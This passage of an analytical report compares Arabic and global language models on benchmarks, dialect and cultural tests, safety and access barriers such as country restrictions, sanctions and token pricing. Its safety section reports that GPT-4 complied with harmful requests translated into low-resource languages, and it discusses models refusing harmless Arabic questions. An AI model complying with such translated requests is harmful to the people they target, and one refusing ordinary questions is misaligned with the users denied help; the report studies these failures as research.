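A better test would follow similar languages over time, only some of which gained official backing. India offers a promising case. In 2003 its parliament added Maithili and three other languages to the constitutional list that now determines which languages BharatGen's model covers. Bhojpuri, from the same part of India, is still not on the list. Incomes in the two areas are similar, but Bhojpuri has almost four times as many speakers. Bhojpuri should have gained more datasets and models since 2003 if number of speakers decides, and Maithili should have gained more if official status does.

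One pair wouldn't be enough, partly because Maithili has an older literary tradition. Researchers could compare all four additions with the many languages whose supporters asked for a place and didn't get one. They should use each community's own income instead of the national average, and count only text that existed before the models. They should also include languages that have no models, and distinguish models built for one language from those that merely list it.

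To measure transfer between languages, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes Maltese. If the model trained without Maltese still handled the language fairly well, that skill would have come from other languages, most likely Arabic and Italian. The difference in performance between the two models would show how much the Maltese text had added.

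CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, presents EQUATE as a way for funders to find underused capacity. Funders could also test the effect of money. A funder that can afford 50 of the 597 languages could ask which communities want a model, then choose among those by lottery. After a few years, comparing the funded languages with those not drawn would give a direct estimate of the money's effect.

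## Quality: regional models compared with global ones

A language may have models but no good one. Quality can mean four things, and a model may be better than others at one and worse at another. The first is writing and interpreting the language correctly. The second is accuracy about general facts and sound reasoning in any language. The third is accuracy about local facts and customs, such as what a Tunisian family serves at a wedding. The fourth is safety, which means refusing to help with harm while still answering ordinary questions.

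Regional models are built mainly for one language or region. Their developers usually know the local text better than global developers do, but global developers have far more computing power.

### BALSAM

The broadest comparison for Arabic comes from BALSAM, a testing platform that the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language runs in Saudi Arabia. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) describes 78 tasks in 14 categories, with about 37,000 test questions. Only a small group of people can see the final questions, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

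Staff of Saudi Arabia's SDAIA and Humain, Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI and the Qatar Computing Research Institute helped create BALSAM. These organisations also helped build ALLaM, Jais and Fanar, so they had an interest in Arabic models doing well. MEA Tech Watch reports that global models still generally beat Arabic ones in most categories, although Arabic models were slightly ahead in summarisation and about level in creative writing and reading comprehension.

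Al-Matham and colleagues got quite different results at first, when they scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, came first with nearly twice the score of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers read the answers and found that the scoring penalized extra words. When the correct answer was "Paris", SILMA replied with just that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. The scoring also failed to match different forms of the same Arabic word, such as *al-kitāb* ("the book") and *kitāb* ("book").

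The team then asked three people to rate 22 models' answers to 254 questions, on a scale from 0 to 3. The main word-matching score correlated with their ratings at only 0.11. Ratings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.92, so the team used Gemini to mark the whole test. Under Gemini's marking, SILMA dropped into the lower third and OpenAI's GPT-4o came first.

The table gives Gemini's ratings for GPT-4o and three Arabic models.

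| Category | GPT-4o | Fanar, 8.7 billion | Jais, 13 billion | SILMA, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 1.98 | 1.86 | 2.05 | 1.73 |
| Creative writing | 1.93 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Reading comprehension | 2.21 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 2.17 |
| Answering questions | 2.16 | 1.72 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| Logic | 1.92 | 1.53 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Filling in a missing word | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
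| Average, without translation | 2.03 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.52 |

The slight Arabic lead claimed for summarisation is too uncertain to rely on. Jais had the best summarisation score of all 22 models, but human raters ranked its summaries 19th, giving them 2.38 on average compared with 2.72 for GPT-4o's. The raters also scored Fanar highest at answering questions, whereas Gemini placed it well behind GPT-4o. The human results for any single category are uncertain too, because the raters saw only about 20 questions in each.

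Gemini may also favour models from its own family. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring and seventh when people did. The main finding still holds, since GPT-4o ranked first either way and the human raters also placed Jais and SILMA near the bottom.

Much of the gap is probably due to size and computing power, though size alone doesn't guarantee good Arabic. DBRX, an American model with 132 billion parameters, did worse than every Arabic model except the old AraGPT2. It is fairer to compare Fanar with Gemma 2, the Google model of about the same size that Qatar's team built it from. Gemini gave Gemma 1.76 and Fanar 1.62, while people gave them 2.23 and 2.31. The extra Arabic training therefore made little difference on these tasks, and whether it helped or hurt depends on whether Gemini or people did the scoring.

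All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are of mainly historical interest.

### Newer leaderboards

*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a Stanford University leaderboard published that December, ranks language models on seven Arabic tests. The company Arabic.AI helped to produce it, and its model, LLM-X, came first overall and in six of the tests. The best model with open weights was the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which averaged 78.6 per cent. Four of the top ten were multilingual models with open weights.

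Open models built or adapted for Arabic did worse than the other groups. The newest such family on the leaderboard was AceGPT-v2, from October 2024, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge that the models' age may explain the result. The result does not cover Jais 2 or Fanar 2.0.

The largest Falcon-H1-Arabic model ranked first on another ranking, the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, in January 2026. It averaged 75.4 per cent and beat Llama and Qwen models with about twice as many parameters. Hakim Hacid of TII, which makes Falcon, helped create the leaderboard's current version.

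Independent rankings of Arabic models are hard to find because model developers are often involved. SDAIA and Humain staff worked on BALSAM, Arabic.AI worked on HELM Arabic, and SILMA.AI runs its own leaderboard. The people who choose the tests therefore often know which ones their models are good at. The results can still be correct, and Stanford publishes every HELM Arabic question and answer so that others can check.

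### humain-m3

The best result so far for an Arabic model is from humain-m3, which MiniMax developed for HUMAIN and HUMAIN announced in September 2026 (HUMAIN, 2026). According to Yicai Global, it averaged 89.37 per cent on seven Arabic benchmarks, ahead of leading global models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The seven benchmarks have the same names as those in HELM Arabic:

| Benchmark | Content | What it mainly measures |
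|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Multiple-choice questions made from public datasets | Understanding of Arabic text |
| ArabicMMLU | School exam questions from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf | General and some local knowledge |
| EXAMS | High-school exam questions | General knowledge |
| MadinahQA | Questions on Arabic language and grammar | Correct language |
| AraTrust | Human-written questions on safety | Safe behaviour |
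| ALRAGE | Open questions about a supplied passage | Reading and use of sources |
| ArbMMLU-HT | An English test translated by people | General knowledge |

The result is plausible because humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, almost 50 times as many as the Fanar model in BALSAM, and MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. The result is good evidence that a model adapted for Arabic can match the best global models on exam-style questions.

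It is weaker evidence about the other kinds of quality. None of the seven benchmarks is devoted to dialects or everyday customs. AraTrust, the safety benchmark, counts for only a seventh of the average, so a model could lose 14 points on it and make them up with 2 or 3 extra points on each of the others. The 89.37 per cent also cannot be compared directly with the HELM scores, because Mai and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sampled up to 1,000 questions from each part of a benchmark. Their wording of the questions may also have differed.

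The most useful comparison would be between the Arabic model and MiniMax-M3, the general model from which MiniMax built it. That would show how much the Arabic training added, as the comparison with Gemma 3 did for Fanar 2.0. HUMAIN's comparison also leaves out the models that global developers have released since September.

School exams are ill-suited to choosing a model for a bank or ministry. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) introduces a separate leaderboard for Arabic business tasks, such as answering legal questions and reasoning about financial concepts.

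### Fluent Arabic, weak grammar

Arabic marks the subject and object of a sentence with short vowels at the ends of words. *Zāra al-mudīru al-wazīra* means "the director visited the minister", while *zāra al-mudīra al-wazīru* means "the minister visited the director". Most Arabic text leaves out the short vowels, so the two sentences look the same in writing. Readers assume the usual word order or work out the meaning from context.

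ALPS, the Arabic Linguistic & Pragmatic Suite, is a 2026 benchmark that tests this kind of grammar separately from understanding of a speaker's intent. Altassan (2026), in *Arabic AI has a trust problem, not a language problem*, reports that several leading global models were very good at understanding intent but struggled with grammatical structure. The researchers called this a "syntax-pragmatics inversion". One might expect the opposite, because grammar follows rules more consistently than intent does.

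Global models learn mostly from English, where word order shows who did what. They may get the gist of an Arabic sentence from its vocabulary and context, without using the word endings that can mark subject and object. That usually works in conversation, but with a contract, a model could write a fluent summary that names the wrong party as the buyer.

Altassan, the founding chief executive of the AI company OmniOps, argues for systems designed for Arabic. As support, he says that Arabic models beat some leading ones at presupposition and discourse analysis. Presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "he stopped smoking" implies that he used to smoke. Both skills concern meaning in context, so the result doesn't show that Arabic models are better at the grammar he is worried about, though they might be.

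### Customs in 13 countries

The best test of local knowledge in Arabic covers 13 countries from Morocco to Yemen. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, collected 3,471 short conversations about food, weddings, funerals, games and other parts of daily life. Each ends with three possible replies, only one of which fits the local culture. An OpenAI model drafted the conversations in Modern Standard Arabic, and two native speakers from each country corrected the drafts and translated them into their dialect.

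Guessing would get a third of the questions right. The two commercial global models got almost all of them right, and dialect made no real difference to them:

| Model | Modern Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, global | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, global | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA, 9 billion, Arabic | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Hala, 9 billion, Arabic | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Jais 2, 8 billion, Arabic | 74.0% | 71.0% |
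| Gemma 2, 9 billion, global | 67.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, global | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| ALLaM, 7 billion, Arabic | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Fanar, 9 billion, Arabic | 39.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion, global | 35.4% | 35.4% |

The best three Arabic models outperformed multilingual ones of similar size, but Gemma easily beat ALLaM and Fanar. Al Kautsar and colleagues' conclusion that Arabic models do better therefore does not hold for all of them. SILMA offers the clearest evidence that training on Arabic helps, because its developers built it from Gemma 2 and it scored 11 points higher than Gemma 2.

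Fanar's developers also started from Gemma 2, yet their model scored 28 points lower than Gemma. Fanar probably had trouble with the form of the question, which was in English and asked for a single letter. Extra training on Arabic text seems unlikely to have destroyed so much knowledge of Arab life. When the researchers added the country and region to the question, Fanar's score rose from 39 to 62 per cent, while Gemma's rose by 4 points.

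Knowing Moroccan customs and writing Moroccan Arabic are evidently separate skills, since the ranking was very different when the models had to write. GPT-5 rated each model's translations from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect on a scale of 1 to 5. ALLaM scored highest among the Arabic models, with 3.41. SILMA, which had chosen the right reply almost twice as often as ALLaM, scored 1.30, the lowest of any model.

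The Arabic models in the study had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 and Humain's 34-billion-parameter ALLaM would presumably do better. The evidence so far is that training on Arabic helps when models are the same size, but a large global model is more accurate about Arab customs than a small Arabic one.

### Gulf and Egyptian Arabic against other dialects

If the location of funding determined which dialects models handle well, they should perform best in Gulf Arabic. The conversations can be used to test this because each exists in both Modern Standard Arabic and dialect. When a model answers a question correctly in the standard language but incorrectly in dialect, the error comes from its handling of the dialect rather than a lack of information about the custom.

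The next table compares results for Hala, a model from the Saudi university KAUST, on questions that named the country. The percentages combine Al Kautsar and colleagues' figures for customs specific to one country and customs that several share. The last column gives GPT-5's ratings of ALLaM's translations into each dialect.

| Country | Hala, Modern Standard Arabic | Hala, dialect | Points lost | ALLaM's translation, 1–5 |
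|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 86.6% | 85.4% | 1.2 | 3.69 |
| UAE | 78.8% | 76.7% | 2.1 | 3.60 |
| Egypt | 78.1% | 77.4% | 0.7 | 3.68 |
| Morocco | 91.3% | 81.9% | 9.4 | 2.84 |
| Algeria | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 | 3.03 |
| Tunisia | 74.8% | 63.6% | 11.2 | 3.13 |
| Libya | 84.1% | 76.6% | 7.5 | 3.26 |
| Sudan | 82.4% | 72.3% | 10.1 | 3.15 |
| Yemen | 68.7% | 62.3% | 6.4 | 3.26 |

Hala lost almost nothing in Saudi, Emirati and Egyptian Arabic, but 5 to 11 points in the dialects of the Maghreb (north-west Africa), Sudan and Yemen. ALLaM's translations follow the same pattern. Google's Gemma 2 lost about 3 points in both Saudi and Emirati Arabic, 8 in Egyptian and 18 in Moroccan, so the weakness in Moroccan isn't limited to Saudi models.

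Hala's low scores for Morocco and Yemen have different causes. It answered 91 per cent of the Moroccan questions correctly in the standard language, the second-best result of any country, so its difficulty was with the dialect rather than the customs. For Yemen, it scored badly in the standard language too, which suggests that it contains less information about the country. However, three-quarters of the Yemeni conversations concern customs specific to Yemen, compared with 37 per cent for Morocco. Such questions are harder, which explains part of Yemen's low score.

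The amount of text in a dialect and its distance from Modern Standard Arabic probably matter more than who funds the models. Egypt's national programme is tiny compared with those of the Gulf, yet both Saudi models handle Egyptian Arabic about as well as the Saudi dialect. Egypt has a large population, and its films and television have spread its dialect for generations. ALLaM also scored 3.6 to 3.7 for Syrian, Lebanese, Jordanian and Palestinian Arabic, although none of these places has a large programme.

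Neglect of certain dialects may still lead to more neglect. Arabov found little published research on Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic. Developers therefore have few tests that would reveal how badly their models handle these dialects. He also cites a review by Hamed and colleagues of research on mixing Arabic with other languages, which many speakers do in conversation. Most of that research deals with English, although North Africans more often mix in French.

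### Why two scores rank the countries differently

In a third task, the models had to continue each conversation in the right dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of the replies and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also used GlotLID, a language-identification program, to label the dialect of each reply, and counted the reply as correct only if its label matched the one for that country.

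For replies that GPT-5 had written itself, the two scores barely agree:

| Country | Quality, rated by GPT-5 | Correct dialect, according to GlotLID |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 0.968 | 98.8% |
| Algeria | 0.963 | 4.5% |
| Egypt | 0.962 | 90.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.959 | 51.1% |
| Tunisia | 0.958 | 89.3% |
| Libya | 0.951 | 0% |
| Sudan | 0.947 | 0% |
| UAE | 0.947 | 0% |
| Yemen | 0.917 | 0% |

All six models with published results by country scored exactly zero for Libya, Sudan, the UAE and Yemen. These zeros come mainly from GlotLID's labels, which follow dialect groups that don't line up with national borders. The researchers expected Emirati replies to be labeled Gulf Arabic, but GlotLID often labeled them Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia. This mismatch is a much more likely explanation than complete failure by every model.

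GPT-5 scored 93 per cent across Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya when any North African label counted as correct, but averaged 49 per cent when the label had to match the exact country. Nearly all the Algerian and Libyan replies must therefore have received a neighbouring country's label. GPT-5 may have written Moroccan instead of Algerian, or the labelling program may have confused the two.

The quality ratings have the opposite fault, in that they hardly differ between countries. GPT-5 rated its own work, and its ratings tend to be high. In the translation task, it gave its own translations into dialect 4.53 out of 5 and the native speakers' translations 3.86. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with human ones on a sample. The two mostly agreed on whether a translation kept the meaning, but for the fluency of Qwen's Emirati translations they differed by an average of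 3.4 points, where the largest possible difference was 4.

Neither score is a good basis for ranking countries by how well models write their dialects. Comparing results on standard and dialect versions of the same question is more reliable because it requires no judge or dialect labels. But this tests only understanding, so Sudanese people would still need to judge whether a model writes good Sudanese Arabic.

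### Local knowledge in other languages

The gap between general and local knowledge is wider for some other countries. Models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

Such figures can reflect both missing knowledge and a poor grasp of the language. In 2024, Junho Myung and colleagues separated the two with *BLEnD*, a set of questions about daily life in 16 countries and regions, asked in both English and the local language. Models did better in the local language when it had plenty of text, but better in English when the local language was low-resource. Models could therefore answer some questions about communities with low-resource languages in English but not in the community's own language.

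A model can be strong in a language and still lack local knowledge. GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English in Hakimov and colleagues' word games, but the games didn't test local knowledge, such as what people eat in Malta on a feast day. Cross-lingual transfer can help with grammar and reasoning, but it can supply facts about a village festival only if someone has written about the festival in some language.

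Some model errors also do more harm than others. To measure this, Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asks four American, French and Chinese models for statistics about AI in countries around the world, and separates invented figures from honest refusals. Most benchmarks count both as wrong, but a user in Ethiopia would be much better served by a model that says it doesn't know than by one that makes up an answer.

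### Safe behaviour across languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly during fine-tuning, using mostly English examples, and this training carries over only partly to other languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests in English but complied with many of them when they were translated into low-resource languages. GPT-4 could process those languages well enough to answer but didn't reliably refuse when it should have.

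That model is old, and developers now include more languages in their safety training. But safety research still focuses heavily on English. Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages such as Chinese received little attention by comparison. Researchers are therefore least likely to notice failures in the languages with the weakest protection.

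A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. An Arabic question about the history of a war may contain words that a crude safety filter flags as violent. A model that refuses such questions would look very safe in a test made up only of dangerous requests, so a good safety benchmark needs harmless requests too.

AraTrust, the safety benchmark among the seven that Humain used, consists of multiple-choice questions. This makes it simple to score, but picking the safe answer from a list is easier than giving one in conversation. A model may recognise that some medical advice is dangerous and still give similar advice to a user.

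Regional developers are better placed to notice local dangers, such as an insult only Iraqis would understand. Yet people in the same country may disagree about what is safe. Yasser Ashraf and colleagues at MBZUAI wrote 5,799 Arabic safety questions in 2025 and judged the answers to sensitive ones twice, once from a government's viewpoint and once from an opposition's. An answer that criticises a ruler may be acceptable from one viewpoint and harmful from the other, so a single safety score cannot show which model is better.

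*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes a test of the model behind Humain's public chatbot, including how it responds to unsafe requests and handles five dialects. The test ran 23 prompts five times each and used three global models as judges, which reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. But the prompts cover dialects, facts, arithmetic, creative writing and safety, so each area has only a handful, too few to establish that a public service is safe.

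### Translated questions

BALSAM includes 483 small datasets that its creators translated from English and only 16 that they wrote from scratch. Some translations sound foreign. Al-Matham and colleagues mention the phrase "the Messenger of Islam Muhammad", where Arabic speakers would normally say "the Prophet Muhammad". They plan to remove translated material from future versions.

A test's subject matter can be foreign too. ArbMMLU-HT is based on MMLU, an English test that includes questions on American law and history. A model's answers to these questions show little about how useful it would be to a lawyer in Cairo. The questions also probably favour global models, which were trained on far more text about American law.

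But translation can't explain all of the global models' lead. Al Kautsar and colleagues based their conversations on scenarios written for Arab countries, and GPT-5 still got 94 per cent right. An OpenAI model drafted the conversations, which might have given GPT-5 some advantage. But native speakers rewrote them to remove clues to the right answer, and Google's Gemini did just as well.

Tests written in Arabic can also be narrow. Arabov cites a review of more than 40 Arabic benchmarks, in which Alzubaidi and colleagues criticised the benchmarks for rarely testing multi-turn conversations or whether a model's knowledge is up to date.

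### Leaked questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may reproduce memorized answers. Researchers publish these questions, and other people copy them to websites that crawlers visit. ArabicMMLU and the other benchmarks included in humain-m3's average had been public for at least a year by September 2026. There is no evidence that humain-m3 or its competitors benefited from this, but developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule it out.

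BALSAM's hidden questions are a partial solution. Its creators took many of them from public collections, so a model may have seen a question even if its developer doesn't know that BALSAM uses it. To test a closed model, the platform also has to send its questions to a company's servers, where the company could in principle store them, though it would not receive the answers.

SILMA.AI built leak detection into *ABBL*, its own Arabic leaderboard. The benchmark has only 470 human-checked questions, covering 22 language skills. A small test is easy to run and check, but its results are less precise. If every answer were marked either right or wrong, two models scoring about 80 per cent would have to differ by roughly 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Each skill has about 21 questions on average, so one wrong answer would lower a model's score for that skill by almost 5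 points.

Simple mistakes can also distort results. In the first version of HELM Arabic, a programming error left out passages that models needed to answer some questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. Mai and colleagues corrected this in June 2026, which slightly changed some scores. Other researchers could trace the error because the code and the models' answers were public, which they couldn't do if a company published only its average score.

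## Access: who can use a capable model, and at what price

A person has access to a capable model only if four conditions hold at once:

1. The company that runs the service allows it in the person's country.
2. The person can afford it.
3. The person's device and internet connection can handle it.
4. The model understands the language or dialect the person speaks or writes.

A single barrier, such as location, price, connectivity or language, can keep someone from using a capable model. Until September 2026, an engineer in Damascus with a new phone, a good salary and perfect Modern Standard Arabic couldn't open Google's Gemini without disguising their location. A developer in Yemen may be allowed to use OpenAI's models but unable to pay for the amount of text an app would process. A Sudanese farmer may live in a country where ChatGPT is permitted and free but have no signal. A Moroccan who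 speaks only a Berber language may have a connected phone and still get nothing useful from a chatbot.

A figure for any one condition is therefore a poor guide to access as a whole. If each of the four conditions holds for 80 per cent of a country's people, the share with access could range from 20 per cent, if nobody fails more than one, to 80 per cent, if the same people fail all four. If the failures were unrelated, it would be 41 per cent. In practice they overlap a lot, because people who are poor are also more likely to be offline and to speak a language with little text. Removing one barrier then helps fewer people than it seems to, because many of the people it affects also face another.

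### Which Arab countries the companies serve

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where people may use their services. The table compares the lists, as they stood before August 2026, with the 22 members of the Arab League.

| Company | Service | Arab League members listed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 21 | Syria |
| Google | Gemini API and AI Studio, for developers | 21 | Syria |
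| Anthropic | Claude | 17 | Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria, Yemen |

The five Arab League countries missing from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* have about 140 million people, more than a quarter of the League's population. US sanctions can't be the whole reason. OpenAI and Google are also American companies and must obey the same sanctions, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Google's list both include all of these countries except Syria.

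Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as the grounds for excluding regions, but it is mostly about China and doesn't explain the Arab cases. War is a likely factor, since Anthropic's list of supported countries also omits Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mali, Myanmar and South Sudan, which have all had recent civil wars or insurgencies. However, the list includes Haiti and Burkina Faso, so the company can't be applying a simple rule about violence.

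Anthropic's list omits Ethiopia, so most of the world's Amharic speakers can't use Claude where they live, however good its Amharic is. The same goes for Burmese speakers in Myanmar, which is also missing from Google's developer list. OpenAI lists both countries.

People in unlisted countries often use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. But OpenAI may suspend accounts used from outside the listed countries. It also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Someone who lives in Beirut and takes a laptop to Damascus may still see the error message after returning home, until they clear the browser's stored data.

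A place on the list doesn't guarantee access to the newest models either. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement quoted that day by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

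### Syria after sanctions

Syria is the best case for seeing how much sanctions matter, because the United States has removed most of them in the past year and a half. Google's restrictions there go back to an order that President George W. Bush signed in May 2004, according to PPC Land's *Google removes Syria from advertising sanctions list effective August 2025*. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), from the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out how the government dismantled them:

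| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | The president ends the general sanctions programme |
| August 2025 | Google opens its advertising service to Syria |
| 2 September 2025 | Software and goods with mainly civilian uses no longer need an export licence |
| 18 December 2025 | The United States repeals the Caesar Act, which threatened foreign companies that dealt with the Syrian government |
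| 24 August 2026 | The State Department removes Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| 9 September 2026 | Syria's communications ministry announces that Gemini works without a VPN |

The two Google entries come from other sources. Deeb (2026) reports for the Syrian state news agency, in *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*, that the ministry blamed the earlier restrictions on sanctions imposed under the former regime.

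That is true of how the block began, but not obviously of its last year. Gemini opened more than 14 months after the main sanctions ended and a year after Google started selling advertising to Syrians, but only 16 days after the terrorism delisting. Google may have been waiting for that decision, since the designation brought additional legal risks and made banks and suppliers nervous. Or it may have taken a long time to review a small market where it expected little revenue. Google hasn't given a reason, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

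Other companies have moved more slowly or less clearly. In *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked why the company still blocks Syrians when the sanctions are gone. Someone replied that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced an opening since. The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits* reports that Syrians found Microsoft's app store sometimes worked without a VPN, and that Microsoft didn't comment.

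Sanctions can cut off a country's access almost immediately, but lifting them only permits companies to return. Companies have little reason to hurry back to a country of about 25 million people with low incomes.

### What a page of Arabic costs

Most people who chat with a model pay nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text conversations, according to the Syrian news site عكس السير (*«OpenAI» تلغي قيود الرسائل النصية في «ChatGPT» المجاني بعد تجاوز مليار مستخدم*, 2026). By then more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week. Prices matter more to people who want a paid subscription, and most of all to developers, who pay by the token to use a model in their own products.

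When providers charge by the token, the same text costs more in some languages than in others. For the 2023 paper *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues at Oxford ran translations of the same 2,000 or so sentences through the tokenizers of 17 models. The tokenizer OpenAI then used for ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced about three times as many tokens for Arabic as for English, and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, also from 2023, Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues examined 22 languages and found that speakers of many languages paid more for worse answers, and that these speakers tended to live in countries where people could least afford the service.

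Those figures still circulate, but they are badly out of date for large languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages:

| Language | Tokens, old tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4o | Old ratio to English | New ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
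| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

OpenAI's comparison rests on a single greeting that the company chose. The old ratio for Arabic is well below the threefold gap that Petrov and colleagues measured on real text, so the new ratio probably understates the gap too. The larger counts by Alakeel and colleagues are a better basis for estimating a bill.

Suppose a company in Cairo wants a model to read a one-page letter and write a one-page reply. Each page has 500 words in English but perhaps 425 in Arabic, because Arabic attaches words like "and" and "the" to the next word. Flowith (2026), a software company's blog, lists Anthropic's early 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the same calculation works for any price list.

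At 1.25 tokens per word, the English page is 625 tokens. Reading it costs 0.19 cents and writing the reply costs 0.94 cents, or 1.1 cents in total. The next table shows the same calculation for Arabic, using token counts measured on other companies' models, so the figures illustrate the range and are not actual Claude charges.

| Page | Tokens per word | Tokens per page | One letter and reply | 100,000 letters and replies |
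|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 | 625 | 1.1 cents | $1,125 |
| Arabic, as GPT-4o splits it | 1.76 | 748 | 1.3 cents | $1,346 |
| Arabic, at the rate in the recent medical tests | 2.4 | 1,020 | 1.8 cents | $1,836 |
| Arabic, as GPT-4 split it in 2023 | 4.01 | 1,704 | 3.1 cents | $3,067 |

The third row overstates the gap between Arabic and English, because those medical tests also counted more tokens per English word, 1.5 to 1.6. At that rate, the English page would cost 1.4 cents and the Arabic page about 30 per cent more. A fair estimate of the Arabic surcharge for recent models is therefore 20 to 30 per cent, down from nearly 200 per cent in 2023. Writing in Egyptian dialect doesn't increase the surcharge.

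The choice of model now affects the price more than the choice between English and Arabic. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which makes the same letter two-thirds more expensive than with Sonnet. With many models, users also pay for the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This reasoning can be far longer than the answer, and if it is in English, its price doesn't depend on the user's language.

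Text in small languages may still take many more tokens than the same text in English, since a company has little commercial reason to train its tokenizer on a language like Shan. At 15 times the English token count, the letter and its reply would cost 17 cents.

Income matters far more than any of this. The companies charge mostly in dollars, and a $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year. That is about 0.5 per cent of GDP per person in the Emirates, 7 per cent in Egypt and roughly half in Yemen, and most people earn less than GDP per person. Customers also need a way to pay. Flowith writes that Anthropic accepts the main international credit cards and, in some regions, local payment methods. Many adults in Egypt, Sudan and Yemen don't have an international credit card.

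### Devices and connections

Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to UN figures cited by Okolo and Raji. Token prices and lists of supported countries make no difference to the other 73 per cent.

A slow connection is enough for exchanging text with a chatbot, since a page of Arabic is about 5 kilobytes, far less than a photograph, though the app or web page is much larger. The phone is a somewhat bigger obstacle. In 2024 Google required at least 2 gigabytes of memory and Android 10, which came out in 2019, for the Gemini app. Many cheap second-hand phones fall short of that, but their owners may still be able to use a chatbot in the browser.

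Speaking to a model takes more data and a steadier connection than typing. People who can't read, or whose dialect has no standard spelling, need speech most, but they are also more likely to live where the network is weak.

### Who uses AI

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that in some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10 per cent did.

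Microsoft publishes the most detailed estimates of generative AI use by country. It starts with usage data from its own software and adjusts for how many people have computers, phones and internet access. For the second half of 2025, it estimated that 16.3 per cent of the world's people had used a generative AI tool. The figure was 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 per cent, while the United States had 28.3 per cent.

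Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of whom work in English, so the Emirati figure is not good evidence of success for Arabic. Microsoft's estimates are less reliable for poor countries, where most people go online by phone, because the company sees much more of the activity on Windows computers than on phones.

Anthropic's Economic Index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, a country with 1 per cent more income per person tended to have 0.7 per cent more use per person. By that relationship, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the use per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The index covers only Claude, so it can't measure AI use in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

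Neither comparison separates the effect of language from that of wealth. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), by Amit Misra and colleagues at Microsoft, tries to separate them. It compares countries where low-resource languages dominate with other countries, using a regression to adjust for income, internet access and population. The share of people using AI was about 20 per cent lower in the first group than those factors would predict, so a country with a predicted share of 10 per cent would have an actual share of about 8 per cent.

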